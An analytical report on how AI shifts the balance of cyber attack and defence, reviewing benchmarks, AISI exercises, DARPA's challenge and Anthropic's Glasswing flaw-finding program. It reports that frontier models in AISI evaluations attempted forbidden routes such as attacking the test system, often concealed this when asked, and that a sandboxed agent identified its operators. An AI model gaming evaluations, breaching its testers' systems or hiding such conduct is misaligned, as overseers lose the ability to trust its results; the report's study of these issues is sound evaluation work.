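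Outside Google, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from the cost of an attack to the harm it does. It models nine kinds of attack, each broken into steps with ATT&CK. In each model, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because these factors are multiplied, the expected damage would roughly double if AI raised each by 20%, a change that might not look alarming in any single row of a map.

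To link the factors to AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how the factors would change as AI models scored higher on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts did this for only one of the nine attacks, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the rest. In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is right, because the simulated experts tended to give lower and more confident estimates than the humans did. The method also relies on benchmark scores, so any flaw in the scores carries over into the estimate of harm.

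### How test results mislead

Stopping a test too early can make a model look weaker than it is. Agents use up tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and testers usually limit them to control the cost. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that scores rose when this limit was raised. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

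Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the longest ones first, and these most resemble a real intrusion. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound, and a map should record it as one. The DeepMind framework's test allowed the model 30 commands per challenge, which may have been too few for some of the harder ones.

Budgets may affect attack and defence differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on attack, using Cybench, and on defence, using Boss of the SOC, a public exercise in which analysts answer questions about two incidents by searching a company's logs. When Claude Opus 4.8 could spend more than 80 cents per attempt, its attack score rose from 56% to 74%, while its defence score rose only from 91% to 94%. Doubling another model's budget on the defence exercise raised its score by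 less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attackers can succeed more often by spending more on computing, whereas defenders depend more on choosing the right searches.

This may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Opus 4.8 gained more on attack than on defence, but it was already close to full marks on the defensive exercise and had little room to improve. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (7 points) than on attack (3 points).

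Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined sometimes tried to reach the flag by a forbidden route, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. In one case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

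These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results, because staff read the transcripts. They need to do so because the models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines the same problem in public benchmarks. Its researchers ran six models on 240 challenges and had two models judge from the records how each agent reached its answer. One of the judges was also one of the tested models, which isn't ideal.

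The answers to an old public test may also be in a model's training data. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by giving models the Boss of the SOC questions without the logs. Opus 4.8 still earned half the points, and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. Claude Fable 5 earned only 15%, so the questions can't all be easy to guess. A high score on this exercise may therefore partly measure memory, by an amount that differs between models.

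Safeguards can change a result more than any of this. Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, so the score reflects its filters and not its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% while refusing most attempts, and 87% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. (Other things may also have changed between the runs, as its defence score fell from 91% to 79%.) UK AISI runs some of its tests with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access on. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could get the model to do. A map used for decisions about access needs evidence of both.

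An agent's results can also depend more on its scaffolding than on its model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Pettersen and Strümke, 2026) describes a tiny model that found all 9 flaws planted in a test program when it worked inside a purpose-built system. Without the handmade parts of that system, it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. An entry that attributed the 9 out of 9 to the model would be wrong about where the ability came from and what restricting the model would achieve.

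### Attack is easier to measure than defence

Kassianik and colleagues say that evaluations of security agents commonly measure peak attacking ability, with generous budgets. AISI's output fits this description. Between January and October 2026, its blog listed at least eight posts on how well models attack and two on using them for defence. This is partly because the institute exists to look for dangers, and partly because attacks are easier to score, since the agent either has the flag or doesn't. A good defender has to catch the intruder, leave everyone else alone and keep the business running, and the test's designers have to decide how much each of these counts.

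There are now more defensive tests than before. Besides CyberSOCEval, there is ExCyTIn-Bench, in which agents investigate alerts and logs. But *SecRespond* (2026) identifies a gap in testing what agents can do after a break-in, and introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to examine a copy of a compromised machine's disk and work out what happened and how to repair the machine. The gap matches the shortage of papers on response in Shahriar and colleagues' survey.

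A map drawn from this evidence will tend to have numbers in the attack column and blanks in the defence column, where nobody has run the tests. "Not measured" is a better entry than a blank, because readers are likely to take a blank as a weakness and conclude that AI favours attackers.

A score of 80% on an attack benchmark and 60% on a defence benchmark doesn't show that attackers are ahead, so filling the blanks with whatever defensive score is available doesn't solve the problem. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against ranking results across benchmarks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that attack and defence needn't share a performance scale, and that the outcome depends on how the two interact.

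In some rows, though, a test of one side is also evidence about the other. If attacker and defender do the same task up to a confirmed flaw, a model that finds flaws for a CTF team can find them for the program's makers, and the result belongs in both columns up to that point. If the two functions only share a skill, a result for one is only a reason to test the other. If the tasks are opposed, a result for one should not count as evidence for the other. The mapper therefore has to decide how the two functions are related before entering the evidence, or the abundant attack results will end up in cells where they don't belong.

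### A checklist for an entry

After a joint exercise with other countries' institutes in 2025, UK AISI repeated an earlier warning that small changes in method can greatly change a test's outcome. An entry should therefore describe the method in enough detail for a reader to notice when two results aren't comparable. The example uses Kassianik and colleagues' results for Claude Fable 5.

| Question | What to record | Example |
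|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The exact version and its scaffolding | Claude Fable 5 at high reasoning effort, in a standard agent loop |
| What date? | When the test took place, or failing that, when the results came out | Published July 2026 |
| Which conditions? | Budget, tools, safeguards, active defenders, and any checks for cheating or memorised answers | Up to $2.10 per attempt; safeguards on; recorded logs, so no live opponent; 15% of defence points without the logs |
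| Which side? | Attack, defence or both, with "not measured" where it applies | Attack: not measured, as the model refused every challenge. Defence: 88% of points |

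## Reconnaissance and knowledge of one's own exposure

An attacker who wants to break into a hospital's network has to find out which systems are reachable from the internet, what software they run and which outside companies have access to them. The hospital's security team needs the same facts and may not have them. For example, a server from a project that ended two years ago may still be running, or a contractor may have left without anyone closing their account.

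Attackers and defenders both collect scattered facts, work out which ones belong together and rank them by importance. Linking the facts can be difficult because an old email address, a name in a staff directory and a cloud account may all belong to one person. Agents can already do some of this linking. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent it had put in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on its research platform. Although staff had tried to hide where the agent was running, it worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute used this ability to learn what its sandbox revealed, but an intruder could use it to profile the institute.

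Defenders also do threat intelligence, which means following what attackers are up to. It helps them decide which exposures to close first.

### Attackers' use of AI for reconnaissance

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes people asking models to outline large companies' departments and supplier relationships, mostly to prepare deceptive messages. One user tried to identify the exact make and model of a particular target's computer. Ordinary users ask similar research questions, and Google describes research and troubleshooting as the most common malicious use of language models.

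Google also saw a group with suspected links to China run agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One system kept a lasting record of the target's exposed systems and used it to choose its next step. Another looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google doesn't say whether the agents found anything useful or whether either target was breached.

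The agents may also be easy to notice. In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools gave up stealth for speed. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents left distinctive traces.

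### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineering, security and cyber teams used leading models to look for misconfigurations, such as settings that give somebody access they shouldn't have. They searched a copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same defences as the original but no real data.

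The exercise started further in than reconnaissance usually does. The teams assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to gain more privileges, reach other people's data or steal credentials. Some of the results belong under later stages of the kill chain, because the agents exploited the flaws they found as well as reporting them.

The teams tried three methods. They had a commercial coding agent review the platform's private source code. They had an agent work alone in the running copy to try to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. And they had a security researcher direct an agent, approve each of its actions and follow up the best leads by hand.

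Reviewing the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many of them overstated the danger. Some described trade-offs that the engineers had made deliberately, and others described problems made harmless by a protection elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Only the most experienced engineers could sort these out, so source code review ended up taking the most human time.

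The other two methods gave clearer results. Both led to a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an ordinary user access other users' work and data without those users doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The institute has since fixed the problem.

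Probing probably gave clearer results because an agent that has read another user's file has shown that the file was exposed, whereas an agent that has only read the code has made a prediction. Defenders have permission to let an agent test its predictions. An intruder who does the same may set off an alarm, depending on the monitoring. AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did, but its more advanced monitoring picked up some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

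AISI doesn't give the number of false alarms or the hours its engineers spent on them, so the £1,000 is a poor guide to the exercise's cost. An organisation with fewer experienced engineers might also get much less out of the same models. But the case study is good evidence that current agents can find serious exposures in a real, defended platform. AISI tried several models, and each found something worth fixing.

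### Searching code that anyone can read

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published shortly before AISI's case study, describes a larger exercise. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used AI to scan their public code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were already known and under control, while others were new. The critical weaknesses included ways to get past a login and to run code remotely. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

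Human checking was again the limiting step, because the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them. The centre warns that a badly planned search just moves the work onto an already stretched security team. One team passed each set of code through six agents in turn, each challenging the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line of the output.

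Because the code was public, an attacker could have bought the same tokens and run much the same search. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to showing attackers and defenders doing exactly the same task. After the search, the government teams had the advantage of being able to check whether another control already made a weakness harmless, and to fix the weakness.

Public code was also easier for the defenders to use. It had already been checked before publication, so departments could share it with AI companies after little further review. Private code and internal records may need much more review, so it takes defenders some effort to turn inside access into an advantage.

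### Taking stock from the inside

Much of a defender's work at this stage relies on internal records and staff that an outside attacker can't consult. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), a field study inside one organisation, describes how its analysts kept track of machines. They checked the security vendor's system to see which machines were reporting in, compared the results with the organisation's own databases, and emailed the owners of any machines that didn't match.

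*Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this kind of reconciliation. It contains 50 questions about a working company environment of eight systems, including a staff database, two login services and several cloud platforms. An agent might be asked, for example, which former employees could still get into the company's cloud account. The systems have no common key, so the agent has to work out which records refer to the same person.

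The researchers tested four models with different amounts of help. With no guide to the data, the models had to explore the records by trial and error and scored between 0.53 and 0.58 out of 1. With descriptions of the tables, worked examples and a map of how the systems connected, they scored between 0.69 and 0.78. The help also cut exploratory queries by about 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score and failed completely on only 4% of the questions.

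The average score does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with full help, gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 98% of the questions but a fully correct answer on only 56%. It could usually tell that some former employees still had access, but often did not list exactly the right ones. This is a serious fault for a defender, because every account missing from the list stays open, but matters less to an attacker, who needs only one correct name to get in.

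The exact scores warrant caution. Yavin and colleagues work for Sola Security and tested the company's own agent with help from the company's product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both one of the models tested and one of the two judges. The paper also gives two different scores for GPT-5.5 with full help, 0.69 and 0.74. The improvement appears in all four models, though, so the general finding is probably sound.

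Even the agent with no guide could query all eight systems, which an outsider can't do, so the gap between 0.55 and 0.75 doesn't measure the defender's advantage over an attacker. That agent was more like an intruder who has stolen access to the company's records but doesn't yet know how they fit together.

Few other tests cover this work. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Open Security Benchmark* that researchers share plenty of environments for testing agents on attack, but none in which an agent can investigate a whole organisation's security across vendors and have its answer scored. They argue that this holds back automated defence in general, since an agent can't protect systems it doesn't know about. Their benchmark uses invented companies of about 75, 400 and 2,000 employees, with 127 questions for each, but they published it without any model results. They work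 for Sola Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Following what attackers do

Threat intelligence also involves collecting and ranking public information, but the information is about attackers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on the daily work of analysts at a large technology company, who decide which articles about threats deserve attention, search for more on those incidents and draft reports for customers.

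On 488 articles, the models accepted at least 90% of those the analysts had wanted, but most of what they accepted was irrelevant. Chen and colleagues conclude that this may add to the analysts' workload, which seems too harsh if the analysts would otherwise read everything. The published rates imply that about 99 of the articles were relevant and that GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, passed on 98 of them along with about 175 others. An analyst who relied on its selection would have read about 273 articles instead of 488 and missed one relevant article.

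The models did much worse at identifying the ATT&CK techniques an article described. Even for o3-mini, the most precise model, only 35% of the techniques it named were correct, and it found less than a fifth of those the experts had identified. Training models on the company's own security data didn't reliably help, and it made them much less thorough when searching for further information.

All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent could do at the end of 2026. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls the test the most realistic it examined, but notes that it comes from a single organisation and covers models without agent scaffolding. The survey contrasts it with a study in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured knowledge questions. A mapping based only on that study would have rated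 defence much more favourably.

Threat intelligence should have its own entry in the mapping. It shares a skill with reconnaissance, because attackers and defenders both have to judge which of many public documents are worth reading. But attackers are studying potential victims while defenders are studying intruders, and a model that has learned to recognise an exposed server has not necessarily learned to recognise a criminal group's habits.

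### Inside access and the choice of targets

Analysing public information about an organisation belongs under "same task" because attackers and defenders want the same answer, and the government exercise shows that they can get it from the same material. Defenders can also see internal records, test their ideas openly and ask a colleague whether a strange setting is deliberate. Attackers usually can't, but they can look at thousands of organisations and pick the weakest.

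A campaign that Amazon reported in February 2026 shows how useful that choice can be. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, an attacker with limited technical skill used commercial AI services in every phase and compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the victims had nothing obvious in common except one type of internet-facing firewall. The attacker moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences. The case can't show how many firewalls the same person would have found without AI, since criminals were searching the internet for exposed devices long before language models.

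The value of having many possible targets depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 5% chance of having a weakness that a particular attacker can use (the numbers are invented). The attacker can expect to find 50 victims. If all the organisations start checking themselves with AI and the chance falls to 1%, the attacker can still expect to find 10. A criminal who has time for only ten break-ins may hardly notice the change, especially if AI has made the search easy. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry now has a 1% chance of success instead of 5%.

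The defender's inside access therefore probably matters more against the persistent groups that Lockheed Martin designed the kill chain to counter, while the attacker's choice of targets probably matters more when the attackers are ordinary criminals. Nobody has measured either advantage properly.

Testers could measure the value of inside access by running one model on the same organisation, with the same budget, under three conditions: with only what an outsider can see, with the internal records, and with the records plus a guide to them. They would count the real exposures, the false alarms and the hours staff spent checking. Yavin and colleagues compared only the conditions with internal records. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to extend its exercise from public code to closed systems, which could supply part of the missing comparison if it publishes how many findings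 of each kind were real. If a model with only the outside view found nearly everything an intruder could use, inside access would be worth little at this stage.

Measuring how attackers choose targets would require data from many organisations over time on how long their exposures stay open and how often intruders get in. If organisations that check themselves with AI suffer fewer break-ins but the total number stays the same, attackers are moving on to organisations that don't. A fall in the total would suggest that attackers are running out of easy targets.

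## Finding and fixing software flaws

Many intrusions start from a mistake in a program. If the program's makers don't know about the mistake yet, security researchers call it a zero-day, because the makers have had zero days to fix it. Looking for such mistakes is the first half of the map's weaponization row, and up to a point attackers and defenders do it the same way.

In the PDF reader, for instance, an agent might notice that the code for loading fonts uses a length given in the file without checking it. This is only a candidate flaw, since another part of the program may check the length first. To confirm the flaw, the agent has to produce a file that triggers it. Then somebody has to judge how severe it is, which depends on whether a stranger can trigger it, whether it works with normal settings, and whether it only crashes the program or gives control of the machine. The program's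 makers need this judgement to decide what to fix first, and an intruder needs it to decide whether the flaw is worth more work.

Once a flaw is found, an intruder needs only one working exploit, even one that fails on some machines, while the software's makers need a correct patch on every customer's machine. An outsider who finds the flaw also has to tell the makers privately and give them time to fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, which is to keep the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

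### How well AI finds flaws

The American defence research agency DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse the August 2025 final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, most of them newly written so that language models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, because a patch is more useful to developers.

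Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The counts for both rounds combine all the teams' results, so a single system would probably have done worse.

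The 77% also doesn't measure what AI added. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds other software varied inputs until something breaks, on 63 of the planted flaws. It used no language model, but it was given in advance the parts of each program to attack, and it found 34 of the flaws. It did well on programs written in C (30 of 40) and badly on those written in Java (4 of 23), where inputs had to be more meaningful to be effective. Much of the final ranking depended on reliability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running after its closest competitors' systems had stopped.

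Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Large companies have also built agents for this work. OpenAI launched Aardvark in late 2025, and TechInformed reports that Amazon and Microsoft use internal agents to find and repair flaws. Google has Big Sleep for finding them and CodeMender for repairing them. The totals reported for such agents are hard to interpret because companies choose which successes to announce and rarely disclose how many incorrect findings their staff rejected.

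Project Glasswing has produced the largest totals. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software. It later expanded the group to about 200, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. In the first month the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. (It may also have searched harder the second time.)

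*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws. The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is shaky because partners with a lot to report may have been the most likely to reply. Outsiders can't check the count either. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking people to trust it, and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

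The evidence from open-source software is better, because people outside Anthropic examined it. By May 2026, Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Such a high proportion of real flaws, in code that many people had already examined, shows that Mythos Preview is very good at finding them, though not whether it is better than rival models.

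In September 2026, Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own FrontierCyber suite, which gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that the testers can verify. Nobody has planted a flaw or knows in advance which route will work. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
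|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they were an unreliable guide to how the models performed. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Astra still improved greatly on the older model at all three levels. Its successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which would normally have contained the damage. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

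Some of the FrontierCyber challenges require a new flaw, while others only require the model to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Success requires a working attack, so a model that found a flaw but couldn't exploit it would fail the challenge. The zero-days can count as evidence for both attack and defence, but the 39% figure belongs under attack.

### Confirmation and severity

Finding a real mistake in the code is easier to automate than deciding whether it matters. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Most of the gap is probably Claude's error, because the independent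 firms also lowered many of its ratings, though maintainers may play down flaws in their own work.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. Of the first 34 that he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still waiting for a verdict, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In May, hours of checking left only one minor flaw out of five findings that the model had presented as confirmed.

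The 19 wrong findings out of 34 in curl do not contradict Anthropic's report that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are valid, because the two figures measure different things. The 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and those firms count a bug as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. A maintainer may reject the same bug because an attacker could never reach that part of the code. Curl is also a single project that people had already searched thoroughly, so its results are a poor estimate of the overall error rate, but they do illustrate that maintainers have to spend time checking wrong reports.

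At this step, the same model with the same error rate is more useful to an attacker than to a maintainer. False candidates take both of them time to check, but an attacker can pick the five most promising out of a hundred and ignore the rest. A maintainer who does that may miss a flaw that somebody will exploit.

### Whether the patch is right

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying flaw, for example by rejecting only the file that triggered the crash. In the DARPA final, most systems checked their patches by rebuilding the program, rerunning the input that caused the crash and running the project's own tests. The organisers then tested every patch against the triggering inputs pooled from all seven teams, which caught some fixes that were too narrow.

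Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two AI agents a triggering input and an error log for each of 63 flaws, then had two people check every patch that passed the automatic tests. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly patched 33 flaws, and a simple agent built for security work correctly patched 31. Some other patches passed all the automatic tests but were wrong. The language models cost about $341 in total, and the manual checking took two person-weeks.

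Both agents used a model from February 2025, so their success rates are well out of date, but the ratio between the two costs may still hold. A better model writes more patches that look right, but someone still has to check that they are correct, at least until automatic tests are good enough to replace a reviewer.

The DARPA systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. These numbers are small, but the difference is a reason not to treat "can patch software" as one ability in the map.

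AI-written code can also introduce new flaws. The Hacker News cites a finding by the security company Veracode that roughly 44% of code-generation tasks introduced a security weakness. The rate may be much lower for patches, because Veracode tested code in general and a patch is usually a few lines with a clear purpose. Maintainers still have to check an AI-written patch for new flaws as well as for the old one.

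### An agent that attacks and an agent that repairs

*PenHeal* (Huang and Zhu, 2024) is an early attempt to combine finding and fixing software flaws in one system, built with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The user gives it the address of a machine to test. One module plans and carries out attacks, records what has worked, and is prompted to look for other flaws when it starts returning to the same one. The other module takes the list of flaws and recommends repairs.

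Huang and Zhu measured the testing module by its coverage, the number of flaws it found divided by the total number in the machine. They valued each recommended fix by how far it would lower the machine's vulnerability score, and also counted the time, money and other resources it would need. The repair module has to pick the set of fixes with the highest total value that stays within the resource budget.

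Fixing the worst flaw first doesn't always make the best use of a limited budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 10. Fix A has a value of 9 and costs 8, while fixes B and C have values of 6 and 5 and cost 5 each. Choosing A leaves too little for either of the others, so the total value is 9. Choosing B and C uses the whole budget and gives a total of 11. An attacker may not face this problem, because one good flaw may be enough.

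Compared with baseline systems, PenHeal increased coverage by 31% and the effectiveness of repairs by 32%, and reduced the cost of repairs by 46%. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) names the baseline as PentestGPT, a system that guides a human tester, and repeats these results without testing them again.

The results are weak evidence about repair, because Huang and Zhu designed the benchmark themselves and a lower vulnerability score doesn't show that a second attack would fail. PenHeal only recommends remedies, such as an update or a changed setting, for weaknesses in a running machine. The user has to apply them and find out what breaks. PenHeal's design is more useful than its scores for mapping attack and defence functions, because an intruder could use the first module unchanged but would have no use for the second.

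### What happened to 5,000 reported flaws

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Behind it is a ledger with an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or is about to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. These were the dashboard's counts on 2 November 2026:

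| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Report acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reports went out after one of the firms had reviewed them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, many of whom had asked for all findings, and some of those reports will be wrong. Thousands of confirmed findings hadn't gone out by the reviewed route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many real bugs.

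VulnCheck judges the same project much more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the ledger, in which 217 flaws had the status "fixed" and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. About 4% of these 5,083 reported flaws were therefore fixed. VulnCheck prefers to compare the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%, but this comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

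Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes gives a rate of about 12% for almost the same number of reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, reconciled the two counts. Anthropic counts every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of those 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 12% is the better estimate of the share of reported flaws that have a fix, although it depends on Anthropic's own tracking. Both companies have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

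The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports that the number fixed rose by only 15 between early September and early November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. On Anthropic's dashboard, fixes rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The share of reported flaws that get fixed has improved since May, when a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list quoted the dashboard as showing 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%. Repair is continuing, but discovery is far ahead of it, with more than 50 new candidates for every new fix that autumn.

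Many of the reports were new, so neither percentage is a final success rate. In early September the ledger listed only about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed. Even if all 629 fixes came from that older group, 27% of it would be fixed. Among reports that maintainers have had for at least two months, the share fixed is probably between 12% and 27%, which is still low.

### Maintainers' time

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. In November, 4,458 reported flaws across at most 680 projects had no fix, an average of between six and seven per project. A maintainer fixing that many one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 92 days, slightly longer than the 90 days before the details normally become public.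 This calculation is rough, since minor flaws may take less time and some projects have far more reports than others.

Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaws quickly. But at two weeks per patch, a lone maintainer can fix only two serious flaws before details of a third are published.

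In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that sends its findings to projects that opt in, without human review. The company says in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, and acknowledges that many can't. Skipping review removes a delay for well-staffed projects, but it also moves the checking from paid security firms to maintainers, who have to assess reports they end up rejecting, as curl's maintainers did with 19. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

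Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have done much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's commercial scanning product helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to customers fixing their own code. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The ledger covers none of these fixes, nor any flaws that Glasswing's partners find and quietly repair in their own products. Its 12% repair rate is good evidence about volunteers who receive reports from outside, but a map shouldn't apply it to software in general.

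### Release, installation and the 1.4%

Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released fix may not be widely installed, and there is little evidence on how quickly people install fixes. According to an October 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine, the financial analysis firm Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, even though one would expect them to patch these quickly.

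The number of recorded flaws is also growing. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 new ones in 2026 by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November and reported that VulnCheck credits AI for most of the surge. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). That is more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft also credits language models. A company with enough engineers can evidently produce fixes on this scale, but its customers then have to test and install them.

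Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and Clubic reports that this share has stayed roughly constant. Most of the unpatched backlog will therefore never harm anyone, but if the share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to about 1,400 so far this year. If defenders knew in advance which flaws those would be, they could fix them first and leave nearly 99,000 for later. An agent that predicted exploitation well might therefore help them more than one that found another thousand candidate flaws.

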